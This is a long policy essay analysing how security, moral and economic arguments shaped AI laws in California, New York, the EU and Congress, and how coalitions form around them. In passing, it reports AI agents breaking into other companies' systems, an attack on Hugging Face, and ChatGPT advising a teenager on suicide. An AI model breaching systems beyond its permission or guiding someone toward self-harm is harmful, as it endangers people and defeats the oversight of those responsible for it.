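One argument against pausing AI development is that losing the lead would be worse. Abiri quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, telling Congress that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". An authoritarian government with the most capable AI could spy on its citizens and coerce other countries, perhaps for a very long time. This is as much a moral argument as a security one, and it is the most serious reason to stay ahead.

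Rendall and colleagues answer that racing has three dangers of its own. The rival may win anyway. Fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, possibly over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And a developer in a hurry could lose control of its AI, which would be just as dangerous if the AI were built in America.

The disagreement is easier to see with symbols. Suppose a rule raises the probability of losing the lead by q and lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by p. If L is the harm from losing the lead and C the harm from the catastrophe, the race argument defeats the rule only when

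q × L > p × C

Most defenders of the race focus on L, but however large L is, they also need to show that the particular rule raises q by enough to matter. A long unilateral halt to training might well do that, but a month of testing probably would not. A rule requiring better security might even lower q by making American models harder to steal. The race argument is therefore a strong objection to some proposals, but a weak one to most of those before Congress.

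### The same reason for opposite policies

Security arguments can support either regulating AI or speeding up its development. Trump's 2026 order praises the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but it also sets up tests on the grounds that advanced AI raises new national security problems. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China cited the rivalry between the two countries to recommend a programme like the Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

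The two uses of the security argument conflict over open models, which anyone can download and modify. The new testing framework leaves these models out, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants the rest of the world to adopt American open-source AI. The security case for this is that countries that do not build on American models may build on Chinese ones. But a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, which is a reason to test it more carefully than a closed one before release.

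### Harms outside the remit

An institute with a security remit has little reason to study AI that rejects job applicants because of their race or AI that replaces clerks, since neither threatens the state. The American testing order is even narrower, with a classified test that measures hacking ability and no mention of biological weapons, loss of control, bias or jobs.

Renaming an institute does not always narrow its work this much. In July 2025 the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment was one of the original safety concerns. Other bodies can also take on issues that a security institute drops, such as discrimination at work, which is already illegal in both countries. But legislators may assume that a security institute is enough to oversee AI, and give no other body the staff to examine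 these systems.

### Who gets to see the tests

Officials finished the testing framework in early August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The White House went through it with invited companies and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that outside researchers, American allies and uninvited companies had to guess at the contents. People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", the terms that determine which models it covers. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

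CAISI's results also became less public. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and another White House official about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, named Cairncross as one of the officials responsible and described a dispute inside the government over whether the new order reassigned CAISI's existing work.

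Some of this secrecy is sensible, because developers could train models to pass published hacking tests and criminals could learn from them. But that doesn't explain why the definitions and procedures have to be secret. Critics cited by Nolan (2026) worry that the government is giving the companies it briefed a head start over their competitors. Secrecy may also make the programme easier to abolish, because voters and most companies cannot defend tests whose results they have never seen.

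### Talking to a rival

Abiri argues that a race makes each power wary of binding limits, in case they restrain it more than its rival. The declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, contained only one firm commitment, which was to meet again. If Abiri is right, talks between the United States and China should fail or produce very little.

After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms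 race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

So the race argument did not stop Trump from negotiating with China, only months after he had cited it as a reason not to test models. The talks have still produced as little as Abiri would expect. In one respect they produced less than Biden and Xi did in November 2024, when the two leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and the White House put it in writing.

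The race is probably not the only reason for this. The United States and the Soviet Union were fiercer rivals, yet they signed binding limits on missiles because each side could benefit if the other complied, and they could check compliance by counting missiles. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check what a foreign laboratory is training, so even two governments that wanted an AI treaty would struggle to write one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect cooperation to be easiest where states fear the same thing, such as terrorists with AI or systems that escape control. An incident channel and a phrase about human control fit that expectation, since neither requires a country to give up its lead.

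Britain is trying a broader appeal, based on a danger to everyone instead of a contest between the United States and China. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the Prime Minister's Office. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both countries, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

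In early December the compact was still only a proposal, but it had already become a reason to delay legislation in Britain. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. Under the race argument, a government should not regulate until its rivals do. Britain could end up in the same position if it waits for the G20 to agree, because the group's least willing member would then determine when Britain gets a law.

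## Moral and economic arguments in AI legislation

Governors and legislators explain their decisions on AI bills in press releases, signing statements and veto messages. These documents record the reasons politicians gave in public, which may differ from their actual reasons. Comparing them with the bills shows whether politicians changed the policy when they changed their argument, or only described the same policy differently.

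### Children and chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, later testified for SB 243, a California bill on "companion" chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Steve Padilla, argued that legislators had a responsibility to stop innovation from coming "at the expense of our children's health" (*First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, Office of Senator Steve Padilla). The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3.

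Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October 2025. The law requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

At the same time, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reprints his reasons. He supported the bill's aim but feared it would amount to a ban, and he thought young people needed to learn to use AI safely. An industry coalition had argued it would disadvantage California's students.

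Both sides appealed to the interests of children. That moral argument helped win near-unanimous votes for SB 243, but it did not settle how strict the rules should be. ArcaMax reported that Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, had withdrawn its support for SB 243. The group's chief executive called the new law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

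California went further within a year. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes 13 bills that Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. One of them, SB 1119, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to have safety plans and alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT advised him on how to do it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill. Newsom also signed a law on addictive social media features, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that it would effectively ban social media for under-16s. He had vetoed AB 1064 a year earlier over a similar worry.

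The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The House passed it 409 to 2. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed to ban companion chatbots for minors.

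State attorneys general have gone to court without waiting for new laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". States made similar accusations of deceit in their tobacco cases of the 1990s, but nobody yet knows whether these suits will end in a comparable settlement.

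### Do child-safety laws open the way to wider ones?

Padilla said SB 243 would become the "bedrock for further regulation". So far it has mainly led to more regulation of the same kind. SB 1119 is stricter, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

One clear exception suggests that a child-safety package can include a general rule. In *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), the California Governor's Office listed AB 316 among the measures to protect children. That law stops anyone who develops, alters or uses AI from avoiding liability by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. The law also protects adults, and it could matter a great deal if an AI agent damaged a company or a power station.

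The opposite fear is that legislators will protect children and then consider the job done. There is little evidence of this in California, where Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, two weeks before SB 243. Still, companies may find rules for children easier to accept. OpenAI backed SB 1119 but had opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier models. In Congress, where few AI bills get a vote, a child-safety law could more easily take the place of a broader one.

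California also shows that a state can act on AI risks beyond children's safety without passing a new statute. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

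State Senator Scott Wiener defended SB 1047 in 2024 as a way to prevent catastrophes. He told KQED that the question was whether to let large models make it easier to "shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon". The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took a very large amount of computing power to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to turn their models off.

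Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. But in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted Wiener's main reason for the bill, writing that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could hold back innovation. In a reply published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that the governor thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

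Newsom then set up a group of experts, who recommended transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener turned these ideas into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Large developers must report critical incidents to the state, not punish employees who disclose serious risks, and publish a framework explaining how they follow safety standards, but they don't have to make their models safe to any particular standard.

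The public justification changed too. The governor's office called its announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It argued that safety rules would build public trust and help the industry grow, and Wiener now spoke of a "responsibility to support that innovation". The announcement noted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California, a figure Newsom had also cited in his veto message a year earlier.

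The security argument persisted. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), addressed to state senators, begins its explanation of the law with "public safety, cybersecurity, and national security". The economic case was more prominent in the press release than in this formal message, so the change in framing looks larger in the press release.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 doesn't explain the outcome very well. SB 53 also concentrates on size, since its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The biggest difference between the bills is what they require:

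| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' main reason | Attacks on the power grid, chemical weapons | Supporting innovation while reducing risk | Bioweapons, automated crime |
| Central duty | Prevent catastrophic harm | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
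| Largest fine | A share of the cost of training the model | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New body | A board to oversee frontier models | A consortium to plan public computing | An enforcement office funded by developers |

### New York kept the argument and lost the penalties

The New York case nearly separates the two changes. The sponsors of the state's RAISE Act, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, kept their original argument. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) cites bioweapons, automated crime and a warning that society could lose control of AI. It also mentions innovation, but mostly to argue that safety need not hinder it.

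The bill still became much weaker. An early version required developers to hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. Her opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, City & State New York (2025) reported. She signed the bill in December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those amendments the following March.

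The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The legislators did win back some provisions that California's law lacks, including the 72-hour deadline and the office funded by fees. An office with its own income may be harder to abolish through a budget cut, though the companies that pay for it have a reason to keep it small.

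California's sponsor adopted a friendlier argument and New York's sponsors mostly did not, yet the two states enacted similar laws. This suggests that weaker obligations did more than new arguments to win the governors' signatures. The evidence is limited because New York was copying California, and Hochul might not have accepted any frontier AI law if Newsom hadn't signed one first.

### The EU postpones its rules

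The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its legal basis is economic, since the EU's treaties let it harmonise national rules to make the single market work. But the Act also aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

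In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a report on Europe's competitiveness that regulation was holding back its technology companies. The European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act in November 2025. The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they took effect on 27 July.

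| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; no change for newer ones |
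| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, many national authorities were not ready and the burden on companies was "heavier than expected". It also loosened some duties. Companies previously had to ensure their staff understood AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Some concessions for small businesses now extend to medium-sized ones.

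The delay was only partly a victory for competitiveness over rights, because the late standards were a real problem. A company can hardly prove that it meets a standard that hasn't been written. But the EU could have kept the date and offered temporary guidance, and it chose instead to save companies the cost. According to the regulation, none of this lowers the level of protection. Yet if hiring software unfairly rejects someone in early 2027, the new duties won't yet apply.

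The EU used a moral argument to add prohibitions in the same regulation. Its reasons for banning AI systems that produce sexual images without consent include human dignity, the rights of the child and violence against women. The change followed a scandal in January 2026, when people used the chatbot Grok to make such images of real women and children. Such a ban costs most businesses little, whereas the high-risk rules would affect employers, banks and schools across Europe. That may explain why legislators could strengthen the prohibitions and postpone the high-risk rules in a single vote.

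According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the revision rolled back nothing already in force. The Commission's AI Office gained its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026 as planned, ComplexDiscovery reported, and it can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The delayed rules had not yet taken effect, and neither had the main measures in New Zealand's smoking law when it was repealed. EU law makes outright repeal harder, because the Commission would have to propose it and both the Parliament and a large majority of governments would have to agree. The same procedure would make it hard to restore a duty once the EU had weakened it.

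### Jobs and electricity bills

Job loss ranked first among the messages Seismic tested, and many Americans worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills. These economic arguments have produced policies, but few that affect model safety.

One economic argument for regulation is that data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills. If a utility with a million customers spends $500 million on power lines for a new data centre and recovers the money from all of them over 20 years, each customer pays about $25 a year, before interest, for lines they didn't need. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires regulators to put large data centres in a separate class of customer and charge them for the costs they cause. A Texas law passed the same year makes very large users contribute to the cost of their connections and lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.

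A fair tariff could completely resolve the complaint about electricity prices by making data centre owners cover the costs they create, while leaving them free to train any model. Households would benefit, but campaigners who use electricity prices to win support for AI safety would probably lose some of that support once prices stop rising.

Proposals on jobs also tend to deal with the consequences of AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state on mass layoff notices whether automation contributed. A bill by Hawley and Warner would make large companies tell the Labor Department about layoffs caused by AI. Better figures might strengthen the case for wider rules. But neither these reports nor the retraining fund in Warner's package would require anyone to examine a model, and even a safe model could replace workers.

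Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect the issues in March 2026. Their bill would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a law expressly lifting the ban, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Gizmodo lists the conditions for that law, which include government approval of AI systems before release, no increase in electricity prices and policies to prevent job losses. The findings in the U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with catastrophic risk.

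The bill uses a moratorium on data centers, which are unpopular, as leverage for rules about AI models. But the leverage would exist only after Congress passed the moratorium, and a Congress willing to halt a booming industry could probably pass a testing law directly. The approach might be more useful to a state, although developers could respond by building elsewhere.

### Banning superintelligence

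On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

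In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the sponsors give different reasons for the ban. Sanders makes the moral argument that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future without everyone else's consent. Casar comes closer to a security argument, warning of a risk to Americans' "security, freedom, and lives". Both rely on that summer's break-ins by AI agents. The break-ins may have mattered more than either argument, as in the Engagious focus groups.

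The most common legal objection is that the ban is too broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It doesn't specify which humans. If the comparison is with an average adult, models that people already use at work may qualify, since they can translate, write software and answer legal questions. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

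This objection is strong against the definition but weaker against a ban itself. Congress could compare AI with the best human experts, or rely on the second part of the definition, which covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". Precision matters in a law with long prison sentences because American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids. Reason reported that by November Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

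Other critics think governments have enough law already. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that a panic is a bad time to make policy and ask why Congress doesn't use existing laws. They also suspect that talk of a slowdown suits AI companies that are spending heavily, and that letting these companies coordinate their safety work would create a cartel. The critics have a point, since state attorneys general have used existing law to challenge misleading safety claims and a cyberattack. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. They can't routinely inspect models before release, and lawsuits would be useless after a catastrophe that killed the people who could have sued.

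Religious bodies have made moral arguments for limits on AI, though usually for narrower limits than Sanders wants. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) argues from human dignity that people must remain responsible for decisions made with AI, and supports a ban on weapons that choose and kill targets without human control. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in 2023 asking governments and companies to regulate and use AI with great care.

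Some religious leaders have gone further as individuals. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This is easier to defend than a permanent ban because the policy can change with the evidence. It is hard to find an AI law that resulted from a religious statement. Religious arguments helped change Jesse Helms's mind about AIDS, but he was being asked to fund treatment, not to stop an industry, as a ban would require.

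### Laws too young to have survived anything

It is too early to tell whether most of these measures will last. SB 53 and SB 243 have applied only since 1 January 2026, and companies don't have to send the state their first reports on suicide prevention until July 2027. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European rules on high-risk systems will not apply for another year, and the ban on superintelligence is only a bill.

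The California laws will face their first test when Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor can't repeal them alone, but can decide how much money and staff to request for enforcement. SB 243 is partly protected from weak state enforcement because injured users can sue companies themselves, whereas only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53. Newsom also told legislators that California would have to align SB 53 with any federal standards that were at least as strong. A federal law that replaced California's rules with weaker ones would be a much harder test.

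## How coalitions form around different reasons

People can support a bill for different reasons, so an argument can change who supports it without changing the overall level of support. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, tested this on 12,325 people in Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Poland and Sweden.

### An average that hides gains and losses

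Participants rated three European Union proposals from 1 to 7: producing more renewable energy, using energy more efficiently, and setting a minimum tax on energy for heating and transport. Half of the participants first read an introduction about floods, droughts and food prices, which called for avoiding future climate change. The other half read about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, energy prices and the need for a secure energy supply. Both groups rated the same proposals, so the experiment directly tested a security argument, which the older climate experiments had not done.

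Average support was 4.76 with the climate introduction and 4.79 with the energy-security one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had expected energy security to do better.

They also asked participants which recent crisis had most changed the way they looked at their future, and sorted them into five groups by their answers. The average effect of a frame depends on how large each group is and how the frame affects it:

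average effect = sum over all groups of (group's share × effect on that group)

The effects below come from using the climate introduction instead of the energy-security one:

| Most important crisis | Share of participants | Effect on support | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 24.2% | +0.24 | +0.058 |
| Energy | 17.4% | +0.09 | +0.016 |
| COVID-19 | 17.2% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Immigration | 19.9% | −0.17 | −0.034 |
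| Economy | 21.3% | −0.32 | −0.067 |
| Everyone | 100% | | −0.027 |

The climate argument gained about 4 points on a 0–100 scale among people worried about the climate and lost about 5 among people worried about the economy. Across the whole sample, the net change was less than half a point.

The framing effect on the climate group, measured as the difference between its answers to the two introductions, was only 0.24. Among people who read the climate introduction, the group's support averaged 5.56, compared with 4.53 for everyone else. That larger gap is not a framing effect, because people who worry about the climate would probably like renewable energy whatever the introduction said.

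Lindahl and colleagues attribute their results to a match between the argument and the listener's main worry. But people worried about energy did not prefer the energy-security argument. If anything, they preferred the climate one, though that could be chance. The number of people naming each crisis also differed between the two versions by more than chance would easily explain, so the introduction may have influenced some people's answers. Without a control group, we can't tell whether the climate argument put off people worried about the economy or the security argument attracted them.

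### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a kind of alliance he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet to support the same law. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, and the bootleggers had a financial reason to keep it.

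Yandle's theory was about why regulations last as well as why they pass. He thought a regulation lasts when both moral supporters and businesses that profit from it want it, because the moral supporters may turn to another cause after the vote, while the businesses keep watching the rule.

Such an alliance is vulnerable to capture, in which the interested party shapes the rule for its own benefit. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act led regulators to require scrubbers on new coal-fired power stations, even those burning cleaner western coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, while producers of dirtier eastern coal wanted to take away their western rivals' advantage. The resulting rule cost more than necessary. Philip Morris's support for the 2009 tobacco law raised a similar suspicion, because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to challenge the market leader.

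In AI policy the obvious bootleggers are large developers, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new companies can. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, though, and who has to comply is better evidence. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the richest developers, so it burdens their smaller competitors less. A licence that every developer needed would deserve more suspicion.

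### Agreement without a shared theory

Allies can also have different motives without any of them seeking a profit. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what the law should do without settling why. For example, people may agree that the law should protect an endangered species, some because they think God requires it, some because they think animals have rights and others because they hope to find new medicines.

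Researchers worried about AI's present harms, such as biased software, were often at odds with those worried about much more capable future systems. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that the two groups could work for the same policies without first agreeing on which problem mattered more.

These agreements tend to break up when someone has to settle the details. A civil rights group and a former intelligence official may both support "independent testing of AI". If the testers can run only a few tests, the group will want them to check for discrimination, while the official will want them to check whether the AI could help someone make biological weapons. Legislators can postpone the dispute with a vague phrase such as "appropriate tests", but a regulator or a court has to resolve it later, when the coalition may no longer exist.

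An alliance against a bill avoids most of this trouble, because its members only have to agree on the word "no".

### Ninety-nine votes against a moratorium

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied this moratorium to $42 billion in federal broadband funding. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Sen. Ted Cruz defended it as necessary to keep the United States ahead in AI.

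The opposition had no single argument. Many of the statements below come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list that supported the campaign of the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell:

| Who objected | Main reason given | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors | States must be able to protect their citizens | States' powers, moral |
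| Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank | Big Tech's abuses of children and working families | Moral, states' powers |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | No redress for people whom AI denies health care or helps to defraud | Moral |
| American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers | Injured people could not sue | Moral, with a financial interest |
| 140 civil society groups | People will adopt AI only if they trust it | Economic |

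The most common conservative objection concerned states' power to make the rules, rather than a moral, security or economic argument about AI. Someone could therefore accept it without having a view on what the rules should be. The House passed the budget bill by a single vote, and Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it without knowing that it contained the moratorium. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no had she known about it, StateScoop reported.

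Opponents also had to answer the argument that America must beat China in the AI race. Amba Kak, who helped lead a separate coalition that summer, predicted that the White House would answer every question about jobs or children with "But what about China?", according to the AI Now Institute's *Trump’s AI Action Plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*. The Republican governors (2025) did not dispute the rivalry and noted that states had already banned Chinese-affiliated companies from owning some land. But they argued that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" to win.

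The coalition nearly split over the moratorium's terms. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican concerned about children and her state's musicians, agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). Cantwell replied that the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers" (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)).

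On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise failed. A day earlier, the compromise might have had enough votes to survive. The result is good evidence that people with different reasons can stop a measure together, but it doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

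### Concessions to some of the objectors

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Thirty-six attorneys general objected in a letter, mainly because of scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children and older people (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). In December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which justifies a single national policy on grounds of national and economic security. The order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and restricted some federal funding for states that did not comply, according to its entry in the AI policy database AGORA (2025).

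The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, with some exemptions, including one for child safety, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen notes. If Congress passed such a law, parents' groups would keep the state rules they had fought for, while a law on frontier models, such as SB 53, could be overridden. Many people joined the coalition because of child safety, and some of them could leave if those rules were exempt. The parents' groups might stay if they had come to care about AI regulation more broadly or doubted that the exemption would cover enough.

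The coalition for preemption also includes both bootleggers and Baptists. In January 2026 more than 40 organisations signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), arguing that conflicting state rules threatened national security, raised prices and hurt start-ups most. Signatories included free-market think tanks, a group called Stop Child Predators, and NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two trade associations that represent some of the largest technology companies. The point about start-ups is reasonable, since a ten-person company can't follow fifty sets of rules as easily as Google can, but laws that apply only to the richest developers don't create that problem.

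In June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules with a three-year preemption of state laws. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). State legislators urged Congress to reject the preemption, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Because these objections differ, strong federal safety standards might satisfy the safety group but not a legislator who thinks states should decide for themselves.

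Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had opposed every federal attempt since the order, maintained that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Two letters in one week

The secrecy of the White House testing framework produced an unusual alliance. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish it, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, signed alongside Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which usually want more regulation. The letter appeals to democratic accountability, fairness to smaller and open-source developers, and success in the race with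 China. The fairness complaint had some basis, because officials had left most smaller and open-source companies out of their briefings, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

Groups can support publishing a document without agreeing on what it should contain. The organisers acknowledged that the signatories had "differing views on the role of government" (Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*).

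A week later, 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding safety standards and compulsory audits. Their letter, also released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to let states go further than any federal standard. Only eight of the 28 earlier signatories signed it, even counting Demand Progress and its campaigning arm as the same group. Americans for Prosperity and R Street did not sign, which proves little by itself because the organisers may not have asked them. But both were unlikely to support it, since Americans for Prosperity had led the January letter in favour of preemption and an R Street fellow had signed that letter.

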